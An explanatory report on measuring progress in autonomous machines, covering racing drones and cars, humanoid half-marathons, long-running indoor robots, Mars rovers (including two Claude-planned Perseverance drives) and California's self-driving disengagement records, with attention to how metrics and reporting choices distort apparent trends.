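In 2022, an autonomous drone called Swift beat human champions in races for the first time. Its developers, at the University of Zurich and Intel, describe it in *Nature*. One part of Swift's software estimates the drone's position and speed from a camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. This estimate drifts, so the software uses a map of the gates to correct it whenever it detects a gate's corners. The other part is a small neural network that converts the estimate into commands for thrust and rotation.

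Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained this network in a simulator (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. 100 simulated drones flew at once, and at each step a drone received a reward for getting closer to the next gate, keeping it in view and moving smoothly, and a penalty if it crashed. A single workstation completed the 100 million training steps in 50 minutes.

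A network trained only in a simulator tends to do badly on a real drone, because the simulator's physics and sensor readings are slightly wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues corrected the simulator as follows:

1. They let the trained network fly the real track for about 50 seconds in total. Cameras around the room tracked the drone's exact position, and the network used this instead of Swift's own estimate.
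2. They compared Swift's estimate with the true position, and the drone's real acceleration with the simulator's prediction.
3. The errors in the position estimate looked random, so they fitted a statistical model that could generate new errors of the same kind. The errors in acceleration were mostly the same each time the drone was in the same situation. For these, they had the simulator look up the five most similar moments in the recording and use their average.
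4. They added both kinds of error to the simulator and trained the network for another 20 million steps.

After this, Swift flew without the room's cameras. A second round of corrections brought almost no further improvement.

Swift raced three champions over three laps of a 75-metre indoor track with seven gates. It won 15 of the 25 races and recorded the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. If the two sides had been evenly matched, Swift would still have won at least 15 races 21% of the time, so the races show that it was about as good as the champions and perhaps better. Of its ten defeats, four came from hitting a gate, four from colliding with the other drone, and two from being slower.

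### The Abu Dhabi drone races

Swift's developers ran those races themselves. In April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) held an independent contest with stricter rules. Teams could use only one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor, and could not use external tracking even to prepare. ADMO's *A2RL X DCL Autonomous Drone Championship advances global expertise* reports that 14 teams took part.

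The Delft team won again. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that its drone completed two laps of the 170-metre course in 16.56 seconds, an average of about 20.5 metres per second. The team trained the network on simulated drones whose properties varied at random, often by 40% or more, so that it could cope with differences between the simulator and the real drone. Delft also won a knockout contest against three human world champions. All three failed to finish their heats against the Delft drone, which did not finish the last heat either.

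The human pilot, Minchan Kim, won the second contest, in January 2026. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes his best-of-nine final against a drone from TII Racing, an Abu Dhabi team. At four wins each, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. Neither this narrow result nor the 2025 one shows that humans or machines were clearly ahead.

TII Racing also recorded the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds, according to DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones* (2026). The 2025 time of 16.56 seconds was for two laps, so the two times are not comparable without the length of the 2026 course. Autonomous drones still had difficulty flying together. When four took off at once, two hit gates almost immediately, a third flew off course, and one finished.

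### Racing cars

A2RL also races full-size cars on Abu Dhabi's Formula 1 circuit. Eight teams competed in the first season, in April 2024. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (2026) describes the time trial, in which each team had three sessions of two full laps. The best autonomous lap was 10 seconds slower than professional driver Daniil Kvyat's. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap at 1.5 seconds in the second season, about a year and a half later. At this rate, the gap halves about every seven months.

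Formula Student Germany, a student competition, has a longer series of results on an unchanging course. In its skidpad event, cars drive around two circles as fast as their tyres allow. In 2019, the three best driverless cars took 70% longer on average than the three best cars with human drivers. By 2025, they took only 6.6% longer, while the human times had hardly changed. The gap halved every 21 months.

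However, measuring progress by the size of the gap makes it look faster than measuring it by speed. Over the same six years, the driverless cars went from 59% of human speed to 94%, an increase of about 8% a year. At that rate, speed would take nine years to double. The percentage gap shrinks much faster than speed grows because the cars were already fairly close to human speed, so a small gain in speed closes a large part of the remaining gap.

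### The Beijing half-marathons

In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing, and six finished, according to Smithsonian magazine (2026). Many fell, some spun out of control, and some had their heads fall off. Handlers ran in to steady robots that stumbled. The winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds.

A year later, more than 100 robots took part. Lightning, built by the smartphone maker Honor, won in 50 minutes 26 seconds, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record* (2026). Jacob Kiplimo had set the human record of 57 minutes 20 seconds in Lisbon a month earlier, according to Yang and Li's *Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon* (2026).

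About 40% of the robots in the 2026 race steered themselves, and people controlled the rest remotely. A remote-controlled robot, also from Honor, crossed the line first in 48 minutes 19 seconds, according to LBC. It did not win because the rules multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2, which raised its time to 57 minutes 59 seconds, according to Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon*.

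The two Honor robots were of the same type, so their times give a rough idea of how much self-steering slowed the robot. The autonomous one took only 4% longer than the other. The winning time fell by 69% between the two years, so better navigation can explain little of the gain in speed. Most of it probably came from changes to the robots' bodies. An Honor engineer told reporters that the robot had legs about 95 centimetres long and a powerful liquid-cooling system (PBS, 2026). Self-steering still mattered for the result, because it spared Honor's winning robot the 20% penalty.

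### The yearly change in each series

| Series | Earlier result | Later result | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA desert race, longest run | 7.36 miles (2004) | 132 miles, the full course (2005) | At least 6.3-fold |
| Humanoid half-marathon, winner's average speed | 7.9 km/h (2025) | 25.1 km/h (2026) | 3.2-fold |
| Drone races, winner's average speed | 0.6 m/s (2016) | 6.75 m/s (2019) | 2.2-fold |
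| Drone races, winner's average speed | 6.75 m/s (2019) | 20.5 m/s (2025) | 1.2-fold |
| Formula Student skidpad, share of human speed | 59% (2019) | 94% (2025) | 1.08-fold |

Growth was fastest in the two series that were run only twice. In the drone races, which continued for longer, average speed doubled every ten months up to 2019 but took more than three years to double after that. Even this slower growth was partly due to better hardware. The 2019 drones could produce a thrust of only 1.4 times their weight, compared with up to seven times for the Delft drone of 2025.

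### Why the first few runnings bring the largest gains

At a first running, one or two basic faults often stop nearly every machine. Suppose a hypothetical car has three independent faults, which stop it on average once every 1, 20 and 200 miles. The rates of failure add up, so the mean distance between failures is

m = 1 / (1/1 + 1/20 + 1/200) = 0.95 miles.

Fixing the most frequent fault raises m to 18 miles, a 19-fold gain. Fixing the next raises it to 200 miles, an 11-fold gain. The repairs also come more slowly, because engineers have to see a fault before they can fix it. The first fault appears within about a mile, while the last takes 200 miles on average, or more than ten hours at Stanley's race speed. AlphaPilot followed a similar pattern. Unfamiliar lighting kept the Delft drone from passing any gates in the first race, but it finished the course in the next one.

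A first race also attracts more and better-funded competitors to the second. Registrations for the DARPA race rose from 107 to 195, and the number of humanoid runners rose about fivefold. New entrants matter more when they bring better engineering. The increase from 15 to 23 starters explains little of the DARPA gain by itself, because with the same mean distance between failures, the longest of 23 runs would be only 13% longer on average than the longest of 15.

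Distance and speed stop being useful measures of progress after a few runnings, because a vehicle cannot drive more than the whole course and physical limits cap its speed. If the humanoid winners improved by the same factor for one more year, they would finish in under 16 minutes, at about 80 km/h. Organisers often respond by setting a harder task, as DARPA did in 2007, which ends the old series.

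### Why a known course flatters the machine

A machine that races on a known course can rely on information it would lack elsewhere. The winning A2RL car team of 2025 had a full map of the track, and Swift had the position of every gate. Swift's developers had also used flights on the race track to correct their simulator, and they warn that the system can fail if the lighting changes. The human pilots also had a week to practise on the track, so the comparison was reasonably fair. But a person who has learned one track can also fly others with different gates and lighting.

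Early racing drones performed much better on familiar courses than on unfamiliar ones. A drone won the first competition, in 2016, at 0.6 metres per second. In 2017 another research team's drone finished only a few seconds behind an expert pilot on the team's own track, but the winner of that year's competition flew at only 0.7 metres per second. De Wagter and colleagues attribute such differences to conditions that teams could not prepare for, such as misplaced gates, stage lighting and moving crowds. In their simulations, the drone coped when the gates were 3 metres from their mapped positions, but finished only six runs out of ten when they were 5 metres off.

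Teams could prepare less in this way for the 2005 desert race, because they learned the route only two hours before the start. The GPS points marked Stanley's rough route but did not show exactly where the ground was safe. On the hardest mountain pass, Stanley drove on average 66 centimetres to the right of the GPS centre line. Thrun and colleagues suspect that following the line would have been fatal in many places.

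Repeated attempts also make a machine look more reliable than it is. In the 2025 Abu Dhabi time trial, each team could fly as often as it liked for 15 minutes, and only its fastest time counted. Delft's winning network completed five of its seven flights. At that success rate, a team with four attempts has a 99% chance of recording at least one time. The same network crashed at least once every 1.2 kilometres on average. Delft's most reliable network failed about once every 2.9 kilometres, but its best time was around 23 seconds, so it would have lost to the winning network.

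## Robots left to run for weeks or years: indoors, on pavements and on Mars

Stanley finished the desert race in about seven hours, and the racing drones flew for seconds at a time. A fault that stops a robot once a week would rarely show up in runs that short. Such faults have time to appear when researchers leave a robot running for days or years, and researchers can measure its reliability by how often people have to rescue it.

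### Museum guides

In 1997, the robot RHINO spent six days guiding visitors around a museum in Bonn. It operated for 47 hours and drove 18.6 kilometres (Burgard, 1999). Its average speed was 37 centimetres per second, so it was moving for only about 14 of those hours.

Many visitors tried to make RHINO fail. They blocked its way, tried to push it towards a staircase, and lined up so that its sensors would mistake them for a wall. RHINO located itself by comparing its sensor readings with a map, and its software filtered out readings that probably came from people. RHINO could still locate itself when people corrupted more than half of the readings.

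RHINO had six collisions, or one every 3.1 kilometres, all at low speed. Its localisation software caused one. The others came from gaps in the hand-made map and from hardware failures, usually because the team had not changed the batteries in time. Burgard also gives a success rate of 99.75%, because RHINO fulfilled all but six of about 2,400 requests. That sounds more impressive than the collision rate because each request involved less than eight metres of driving on average.

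A second guide, MINERVA, led tours through the Smithsonian museum in 1998. *The Office Marathon* (Marder-Eppstein, Berger and colleagues, 2010) reports that most teams that built museum guides in this period named localisation in crowds as their main difficulty.

### The office marathon

Robots of the 1990s also had trouble with objects that stick out above the floor. AFCEA's *Mobile Robots Learn Self-Reliance* describes robots at Carnegie Mellon University that roamed the halls at night without supervision. Their flat maps left out overhangs, so the robots often got caught under a potted palm.

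Willow Garage, a robotics company in California, addressed this problem with a three-dimensional map. Its robot, the PR2, divided the space around it into cells 2.5 centimetres wide and about 8 centimetres tall, and labelled each one occupied, free or unknown. A laser on a tilting mount swept the space ahead. When a beam hit something, the program marked that cell as occupied and every cell the beam had passed through as free.

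If a person walked away, later beams passed through where they had stood and cleared it. A table that the laser had not swept recently stayed in the map. The program treated unknown space, such as the area behind a blind corner, as impassable, so the robot slowed down or took the corner wide. Applying this rule strictly would have made the robot too slow, because one laser sweep took about three seconds, so the team let it cross a spot if the laser had scanned at least three quarters of the cells above that spot.

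The PR2 drove 26.2 miles (42 kilometres) around the company's offices in about 30 hours without needing to be rescued, although people surrounded it and deliberately cornered it. When its battery ran low, it drove to a charging station and emailed a request for someone to plug it in. If this was the team's first attempt at the marathon, we can be 95% confident that the robot's mean distance between failures was at least 14 kilometres, because it drove 42 kilometres without one.

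### The CoBots

From 2011 to 2014, Carnegie Mellon University ran four robots, the CoBots, on 12 floors of office buildings, where they escorted visitors and carried objects. *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) reports 3,199 outings totalling 1,006 kilometres. Operators had to correct a robot's estimate of its own position 222 times, or once every 4.5 kilometres on average. About 94% of the outings needed no correction.

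More than 80% of the corrections came within half a kilometre of the start. Biswas and Veloso blame this mostly on operators who had entered the wrong starting position. But the average outing was 0.31 kilometres long, so most of the driving also took place within half a kilometre of the start. If outing lengths followed an exponential distribution, the share of driving within that distance would be 1 − exp(−0.5/0.31), or about 80%. A constant risk of getting lost could therefore have produced much the same pattern.

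In February 2014, the team replaced the localisation software. The old program ignored anything that did not match its map of walls. The new one used chairs and tables as temporary landmarks, so the robot could estimate how far it had moved even when it could see little of the walls. On the floors with enough data to compare, the mean distance between corrections rose from 4.8 to 8.1 kilometres. On one floor where furniture hid most of the walls, it rose from 0.6 to 4.4 kilometres. The robots were the same, so better software probably explains most of this gain, though the two programs ran in different periods.

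### STRANDS

The CoBots could not recharge themselves, so each outing lasted hours at most. STRANDS, a European research project, aimed to build robots that could run for weeks. It put one in a security company's office in England and another in a care home in Vienna, where they checked fire doors, guided visitors and gave out information. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports four deployments totalling 104 days and 116 kilometres.

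A run ended when a robot failed beyond recovery or when an expert had to step in without the robot asking for help. In 2014, the robots made 36 runs that lasted 28 hours on average, and most failures were software crashes. In 2015, there were only seven runs, averaging nearly nine days. The average rose almost eightfold in a year, another case in which fixing the first few faults brought a very large improvement.

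Most of the failures in 2015 were unrelated to navigation. A decorator switched one robot off, bugs in the project's own software ended two runs, and faults in other software or hardware, such as cables and network connections, ended four. The longest run lasted 28 days and ended when the motors stopped responding to commands.

Navigation failed much more often than these figures suggest, but the robots usually recovered. When a robot could not find a path, it cleared old obstacles from its map, backed up the way it had come, or asked people nearby for help. In 2015, the robots recovered 900 times in 68 kilometres, or about once every 75 metres. In 177 of those cases, contact with the bumper had cut power to the motors, and the robot had to ask someone to push it clear.

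### How the definition of a rescue changes the result

| Deployment | Running time | Distance | Event | Distance per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHINO, 1997 | 47 hours | 18.6 km | Collision | 3.1 km |
| PR2 marathon, published 2010 | 30 hours | 42 km | Any rescue, except plugging in | None in 42 km |
| CoBots, 2011–14 | 1,280 hours | 1,006 km | Operator corrects the robot's position | 4.5 km |
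| STRANDS, 2014 | 42 days | 49 km | Failure that ends the run | 1.3 km |
| STRANDS, 2015 | 62 days | 68 km | Failure that ends the run | 9.7 km |

The distances per event for RHINO and the later STRANDS robots don't give a meaningful rate of progress, because the teams counted different events. The reported distance tripled in 18 years, which would be a doubling time of about 11 years. But if we count pushes by passers-by as rescues, the STRANDS robots of 2015 went at most 380 metres between rescues instead of 9.7 kilometres. The CoBots' figure also leaves out help from passers-by, although the robots had no arms and needed people's help to use the lifts.

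The running times differ in a similar way. The STRANDS figure includes nights and charging time, and in 2015 the robots were active for about half the time they were allowed to work. The 2015 security robot took 35 days to cover 44 kilometres, roughly the distance the PR2 drove in 30 hours.

All of these teams recorded their own failures, and some also limited where their robots could go. The STRANDS team drew the permitted routes by hand and marked difficult areas as forbidden. The CoBots kept to fixed corridors and stopped in front of people instead of steering around them. Biswas and Veloso found this caution more reliable over the long term. Direct sunlight could make the CoBots detect obstacles that were not there. Because of the restrictions, the distances travelled are weak evidence of how the robots would perform in a building without such preparation.

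### Pavements and warehouses

Companies now run thousands of delivery robots on pavements and many more transport robots in warehouses. They mostly publish totals, such as deliveries completed or robots installed, which grow with the fleet even if each robot needs help as often as before. To measure reliability, we would also need the distance driven, how often staff went out to free a robot, and how often someone steered one remotely.

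Warehouse robots also have an easier task, because the owner can adapt the building to them. In the early 2000s, commercial robots often followed buried wires or special markers, according to AFCEA. Many warehouse robots still read markers on the floor in areas closed to people, so they can work reliably in large numbers even if they could not navigate an ordinary office.

### The distances driven on Mars

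Nobody can free a rover that gets stuck on Mars. The planet is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, so radio signals take too long for anyone here to steer a rover directly. Planners instead send a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rovers.

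| Rover | Landed | Distance | Martian days taken | Metres per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sojourner | 1997 | 104 m | 83 | 1.3 |
| Opportunity | 2004 | 42.2 km | About 3,970 | 10.6 |
| Curiosity | 2012 | 36.9 km (by May 2025) | 4,554 | 8.1 |
| Perseverance | 2021 | 45.2 km (by October 2026) | 2,006 | 22.5 |

The row for Opportunity stops at the length of a marathon, which the rover took 11 years and two months to cover, according to JPL's *NASA’s HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026). Opportunity drove 45.16 kilometres in total, a record that Perseverance passed on 11 October 2026, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026).

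The average distance driven per day rose 18-fold from Sojourner to Perseverance, which landed 24 years later, a doubling time of about six years. But Curiosity averaged less than Opportunity, which landed eight years earlier, because scientific goals largely determine how far a rover drives. Mark Maimone, a mobility engineer at JPL, told IFLScience that Perseverance could drive several kilometres "in a matter of weeks" if that were the goal.

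The longest drive in a single day depends less on the scientific programme. Opportunity drove 219 metres on 20 March 2005, a record that stood until Perseverance broke it. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance drove 347.7 metres in one day in April 2023 and 411.7 metres on 19 June 2025. At the rate of growth between 2005 and 2025, the record doubles only every 22 years.

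The share of the distance the rovers drove autonomously changed much more. It was about 5% for Opportunity and its twin, Spirit. The usual figure for Perseverance is over 90%, but Maimone and colleagues' breakdown shows that the rover drove only 75% of the distance in the mode in which it steers around obstacles by itself. The higher figure probably includes stretches where the software assessed the ground while the rover followed a path drawn by people.

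The change is large even with the lower figure. If Opportunity drove 5% of its distance autonomously, it covered about 2.3 kilometres that way in almost 15 years. Perseverance drove 31.9 kilometres in its obstacle-avoiding mode in less than five years. That is about 43 times as far per year, or a doubling roughly every three years between the two landings. The doubling time for the longest daily drive is about seven times as long, because people could already plan long drives for Opportunity across ground they could see was safe.

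### How Perseverance computes while it drives

Like the Stanford Cart, Perseverance uses its cameras both to measure distances and to estimate how far it has moved. The second use is called visual odometry. Counting wheel turns would not be enough, because wheels slip in sand. The rover's software uses the measured distances to build a height map and compares possible paths across it.

Earlier rovers had to stop for these calculations, or drive very slowly near rocks. Perseverance has a second computer and a co-processor built around an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. The co-processor speeds up the image processing for both the height map and visual odometry. The rover can therefore keep moving while the computer plans the next stretch of the route, which JPL's engineers call thinking while driving.

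Up to December 2025, Perseverance averaged 93 metres per hour in its obstacle-avoiding mode and 82 when it followed a path planned on Earth. Choosing its own route no longer seems to slow the rover, although planners may have kept control on more difficult ground, which would have slowed the drives they planned.

According to collectSPACE, Perseverance now navigates at close to its top speed, so faster computing could make it only slightly faster. To cover more distance in a day, it has to drive for more of the day. For its record drive, the team had the rover set off as soon as its motors were warm enough and timed the drive to keep the Sun out of its cameras. The drive took about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025).

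### What still stops the rover

Visual odometry on Perseverance has worked 99.83% of the time. Of its roughly 80 failures up to December 2025, 34 happened on a single 75-metre stretch where the ground was so uniform that the software could not find enough features to track. The Cart had failed to detect a white cardboard tree for the same reason 45 years earlier.

The failures stopped the rover on two days. For the next drive, the planners changed the rule so that visual odometry had to succeed only once every 20 metres. They chose this distance because the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after its wheels have turned for 20 metres without moving it forward. The ground there was also firm, so the rover was unlikely to get stuck. After 26 metres, it reached ground with more features, and the software worked normally again.

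Loose ground was a bigger problem on the climb out of Jezero Crater. The planners expected one slope of 15 to 20 degrees to be easy because it looked like ground the rovers had crossed before. Perseverance slipped so much that many drives ended early, and the planners had to send it sideways and backwards to reach firmer ground. At another site, where slip exceeded 94%, the scientists gave up and sent the rover elsewhere. Perseverance's record therefore mostly covers terrain that people had judged passable.

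Wear is another limit. JPL designed Perseverance to drive 20 kilometres and tested its motors for twice that distance. After the rover had passed 40 kilometres on Mars, JPL tested the motors again to 150 kilometres and approved the rover for a total of 100 kilometres.

### Software and processors as causes of the gain

Mars rovers provide some evidence about why navigation has improved. Ordinary computers have become much faster over the same decades, but rovers need processors hardened against radiation, which lag far behind. Curiosity and Perseverance use the same model of main processor, the RAD750.

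Perseverance nevertheless took only a third as many days as Curiosity to drive about 36.9 kilometres. Maimone and colleagues attribute this partly to the second computer and its co-processor, and partly to a mission plan with long drives between sampling sites. A faster main processor cannot explain it. Perseverance introduced the new hardware and new driving software together, so its record does not show how much each contributed. Experience with the CoBots, whose software improved while their hardware stayed the same, suggests that software alone can bring a substantial gain.

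Slow processors still limit what a rover can do, as a recent experiment on Perseverance shows. As the rover drives, its estimate of its position becomes less certain, which limits how far planners can safely send it at once. It could correct the estimate by comparing its own pictures with a map made from orbit, but this takes hours on its RAD750 processor. Perseverance's commercial Snapdragon processor, originally for communicating with its helicopter, is more than 20 times as fast and needs only minutes.

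But the Snapdragon's memory is not radiation-hardened and has begun to fail. The engineers found at least 46 bits that could not reliably hold a 1. They wrote software that avoids the faulty parts of the memory and repeats the calculation until two answers agree to within about 10 centimetres. On 2 February 2026, after a 159-metre autonomous drive, the rover took five pairs of pictures, converted them into an overhead view and matched them to the map. The first attempt failed because of a memory error, but the next two gave identical positions, and the rover accepted the result. A second test two weeks later also succeeded. JPL hopes the method will eventually allow drives of several kilometres from a single plan.

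### The drives planned by an AI model

Long drives also take people time to plan. In December 2025, JPL used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to choose the waypoints for two of Perseverance's drives. Claude used the same orbital images and slope data as human planners to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and then plotted a continuous route. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

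Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Its own software assessed the ground and chose the exact path between waypoints, so the experiment tested route planning, not obstacle avoidance. Two successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a planner that succeeded half the time would have a one-in-four chance of succeeding twice in a row. Both drives were well short of the 411.7-metre record, which Perseverance had set six months earlier on a route planned by people.

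## How often test cars need human help

Test cars on public roads drive far enough to give a measurable failure rate, which two drives on Mars do not. California has published records of how often people had to take over from these cars. Claims Journal (2020) called the records the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public.

### California's reporting rule

Under rules from 2014, every company with a permit to test automated cars in California had to report its mileage and disengagements once a year. Each report covered the 12 months to the end of November, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles*. A company's first report covered a longer period, starting on the date of its permit.

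The rule left out a good deal of driving. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), it excluded driving on private roads, in other states and in simulators, as well as any system below level 3. It also exempted cars running under a deployment permit, which a company needs for a commercial service. The DMV adds that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

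On 28 April 2026, the state adopted new rules that abolish disengagement reports. According to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must instead report the following events, along with their mileage:

- a test driver takes over because a system has malfunctioned
- a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away
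- a test car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more

According to the California DMV, commenters on the draft rules asked for the narrower count of malfunctions because they thought the old rule led companies to over-report routine takeovers. The new counts will not continue the old series, so the reports for the year to November 2025 are probably the last complete set. The new rules do cover malfunctions and stranded cars in commercial services, which the old ones left out. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. The DMV had learned of such events only from social media and the news.

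### Waymo's and Cruise's figures

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has the longest series. Its rate fell from 0.8 disengagements per thousand miles in 2015 to 0.2 in 2016, according to Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning*. Disengagements dropped from 341 to 124 even though the cars drove 50% more miles. Waymo's *The world's longest and toughest ongoing driving test* gives 0.18 for 2017, and Waymo reported 0.09 for 2018, or one disengagement every 11,017 miles.

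The 2019 and 2020 figures come from Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. Disengagements rose from 21 to 292 in 2021, according to techyes.pages.dev's *California autonomous cars miles disengagement waymo cruise 2021*. The 2023 figure comes from The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). In 2025, there were 174 disengagements in 3.35 million miles, a lower rate than in 2024, according to Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

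Cruise, owned by General Motors, tested its cars mainly in San Francisco. In December 2015, they needed help nearly every mile. By November 2016, they averaged 380 miles between interventions, according to WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition*.

| Year to November | Waymo's disengagements | Waymo's miles per disengagement | Cruise's disengagements | Cruise's miles per disengagement |
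|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 341 | About 1,250 | – | – |
| 2016 | 124 | 5,128 | – | 380 (November only) |
| 2017 | 63 | 5,596 | 105 | 1,214 |
| 2018 | 114 | 11,017 | 86 | 5,205 |
| 2019 | 110 | 13,219 | 68 | 12,221 |
| 2020 | 21 | 29,945 | 27 | 28,520 |
| 2021 | 292 | About 7,900 | 21 | About 41,700 |
| 2022 | – | About 17,000 | 9 | 95,901 |
| 2023 | 212 | 17,311 | 0 | None in 583,624 miles |
| 2024 | – | Below the 2025 figure | – | – |
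| 2025 | 174 | 19,234 | – | – |

Cruise's 2018 figure is its total for 2018 and 2019 minus its total for 2019. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) reports 154 disengagements in 1.28 million miles over the two years, and *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data* (thevergetoday.pages.dev) gives 68 in 831,040 miles for 2019. Cruise's 2021 figure comes from *California DMV Stats Reveal Autonomous Driving Safety Efforts* (Choi), and its 2022 mileage comes from *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved* (EnSilica).

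### How the doubling time depends on the years chosen

Waymo's series gives almost any doubling time, depending on where it starts and ends.

| Period | Change in Waymo's miles per disengagement | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | 4.1-fold | 6 months |
| 2015–2018 | 8.8-fold | 11 months |
| 2015–2020 | 24-fold | 13 months |
| 2015–2025 | 15-fold | 2.5 years |
| 2016–2025 | 3.8-fold | 4.7 years |
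| 2018–2025 | 1.7-fold | 8.7 years |
| 2020–2025 | Fell by 36% | None |
| 2021–2025 | 2.4-fold | 3.1 years |

The first year has a large effect on the estimated doubling time, because the distance grew more between 2015 and 2016 than over the next nine years. Using every year instead of just the end points reduces this effect only a little. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all ten known values gives a doubling time of 3.2 years, which rises to five years if 2015 is left out.

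The choice of 2020 as an end point also matters, partly because there were only 21 disengagements that year, so the true average could have been anywhere from about 19,600 to 48,400 miles between disengagements (a 95% range). The fall in 2021 was much too large to be chance, but the 11% rise between 2023 and 2025 is no bigger than the random variation expected with about 200 disengagements a year. Waymo's figures therefore show rapid growth up to 2020, a sharp fall in 2021, a recovery by 2022 and little measurable change after that.

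Cruise's series is much steadier. Its average distance between disengagements grew every year from 2017 to 2022, increasing 79-fold overall and doubling about every 9.5 months. Measured from 2018, the doubling time is 11 months. The 2022 average is uncertain because it is based on nine disengagements, which are consistent with an average of about 50,000 to 210,000 miles. Even at the bottom of that range, the doubling time from 2017 would be 11 months.

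We can't safely conclude from these two series that Cruise had better cars than Waymo by 2022, or that Waymo's cars were worse in 2025 than in 2020, even though both would follow from taking the figures at face value.

### Companies decided which takeovers to report

Companies had to judge for themselves which takeovers met the legal definition of a disengagement. The Robot Report gives the example of a safety driver who takes over because the car seems about to make a mistake. Engineers later replay the scene in a simulator and find that the car would have coped. Some companies would report this takeover, and others would not.

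Most disengagements depend on this kind of human judgement. Safety drivers started 191 of Waymo's 212 disengagements in 2023, and the system started the other 21. In 2017, Waymo attributed 13 of its 63 disengagements to hardware and 9 to software, according to The Robot Report. The most common causes that year were unwanted manoeuvres (19) and perception errors (16). These categories describe what the car did wrong, so they don't show how many takeovers would have proved unnecessary in simulation.

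Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, complained that companies' 2017 reports disclosed some events and left out nearly identical ones. Differences in counting probably also explain part of the spread between companies. In 2020, Toyota's test cars averaged 2.4 miles between disengagements and Waymo's averaged 29,945, a ratio of more than 12,000. Apple's cars drove over 450,000 miles in 2023 and averaged 142 miles between disengagements. Large companies with experienced engineers are unlikely to have differed this much in ability alone.

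A company's own trend would still be meaningful if it counted disengagements the same way every year, even if its competitors counted differently, but outsiders can't check whether it did. Waymo wrote in its 2016 announcement that it set its thresholds conservatively, but it had no obligation to keep them there. Cruise reported more than 60,000 miles between what it called "reportable" disengagements in the second half of 2020, and no reportable disengagements in the last three months of the reporting year.

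Some high figures also come from very little driving. The Chinese company AutoX ranked first in miles per disengagement in 2021 because it reported one disengagement in 50,100 miles. One disengagement over that distance is consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 9,000 to 2 million miles per disengagement.

### Harder streets and new vehicles

There are two explanations for Waymo's fall in 2021, and both may be right. James Jeffs, an analyst at the research firm IDTechEx, pointed out that Waymo had moved much more of its testing into San Francisco, where there are more pedestrians, cyclists and traffic. Waymo said disengagements rose because it had introduced a new vehicle.

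A move to harder streets could account for the whole fall. If half of Waymo's miles in 2021 were in San Francisco, and its cars still drove 29,945 miles between disengagements elsewhere, then an average of about 4,600 miles between disengagements in San Francisco would bring the overall figure down to 7,900. Waymo did not publish separate figures for harder and easier streets, so we cannot tell whether this happened.

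Waymo had warned of this effect in its 2018 announcement, when its figures were still improving. It wrote that it deliberately looked for difficult places and that disengagements there were "actually a good thing" because each one revealed a problem to solve. A company that wants to learn quickly therefore has a reason to keep its disengagement rate from falling.

Nuro, which supplies self-driving technology to Uber, has a similar record. Its cars averaged 5,034 miles between disengagements in 2020, 2,044 in 2024 and 646 in 2025. Consumer Watchdog presents the latest fall as evidence that Nuro's cars are not ready, but testing a new car or a harder area could also explain it.

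Cruise's steady growth is more informative in this respect. Cruise tested in San Francisco for most of the period, so the streets it tested on probably changed less from year to year than Waymo's. However, Cruise still chose the districts and hours.

### The best cars left the record

Once a company trusts its software in an area, it removes the safety driver. These cars can no longer have an ordinary disengagement, because nobody is there to take the wheel. When the company gets a deployment permit, the cars that run under it no longer appear in the reports at all. The cars that still have a safety driver are more likely to be testing new software, new vehicles or new places.

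Companies drove 3.27 million miles in California without a safety driver under test permits in 2023, and Cruise and Waymo accounted for over 99% of them. The total fell to 0.55 million in 2024, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Cruise had lost its permit, and Waymo's driverless cars had probably moved to its commercial service.

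Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. That averages about 22 million a year. Its supervised cars drove 3.7 million miles in the 2023 reporting year and 3.3 million in 2025. By 2025, the series covered a small and unusual part of Waymo's driving, so it could have stayed flat or even fallen while the commercial cars became much more reliable.

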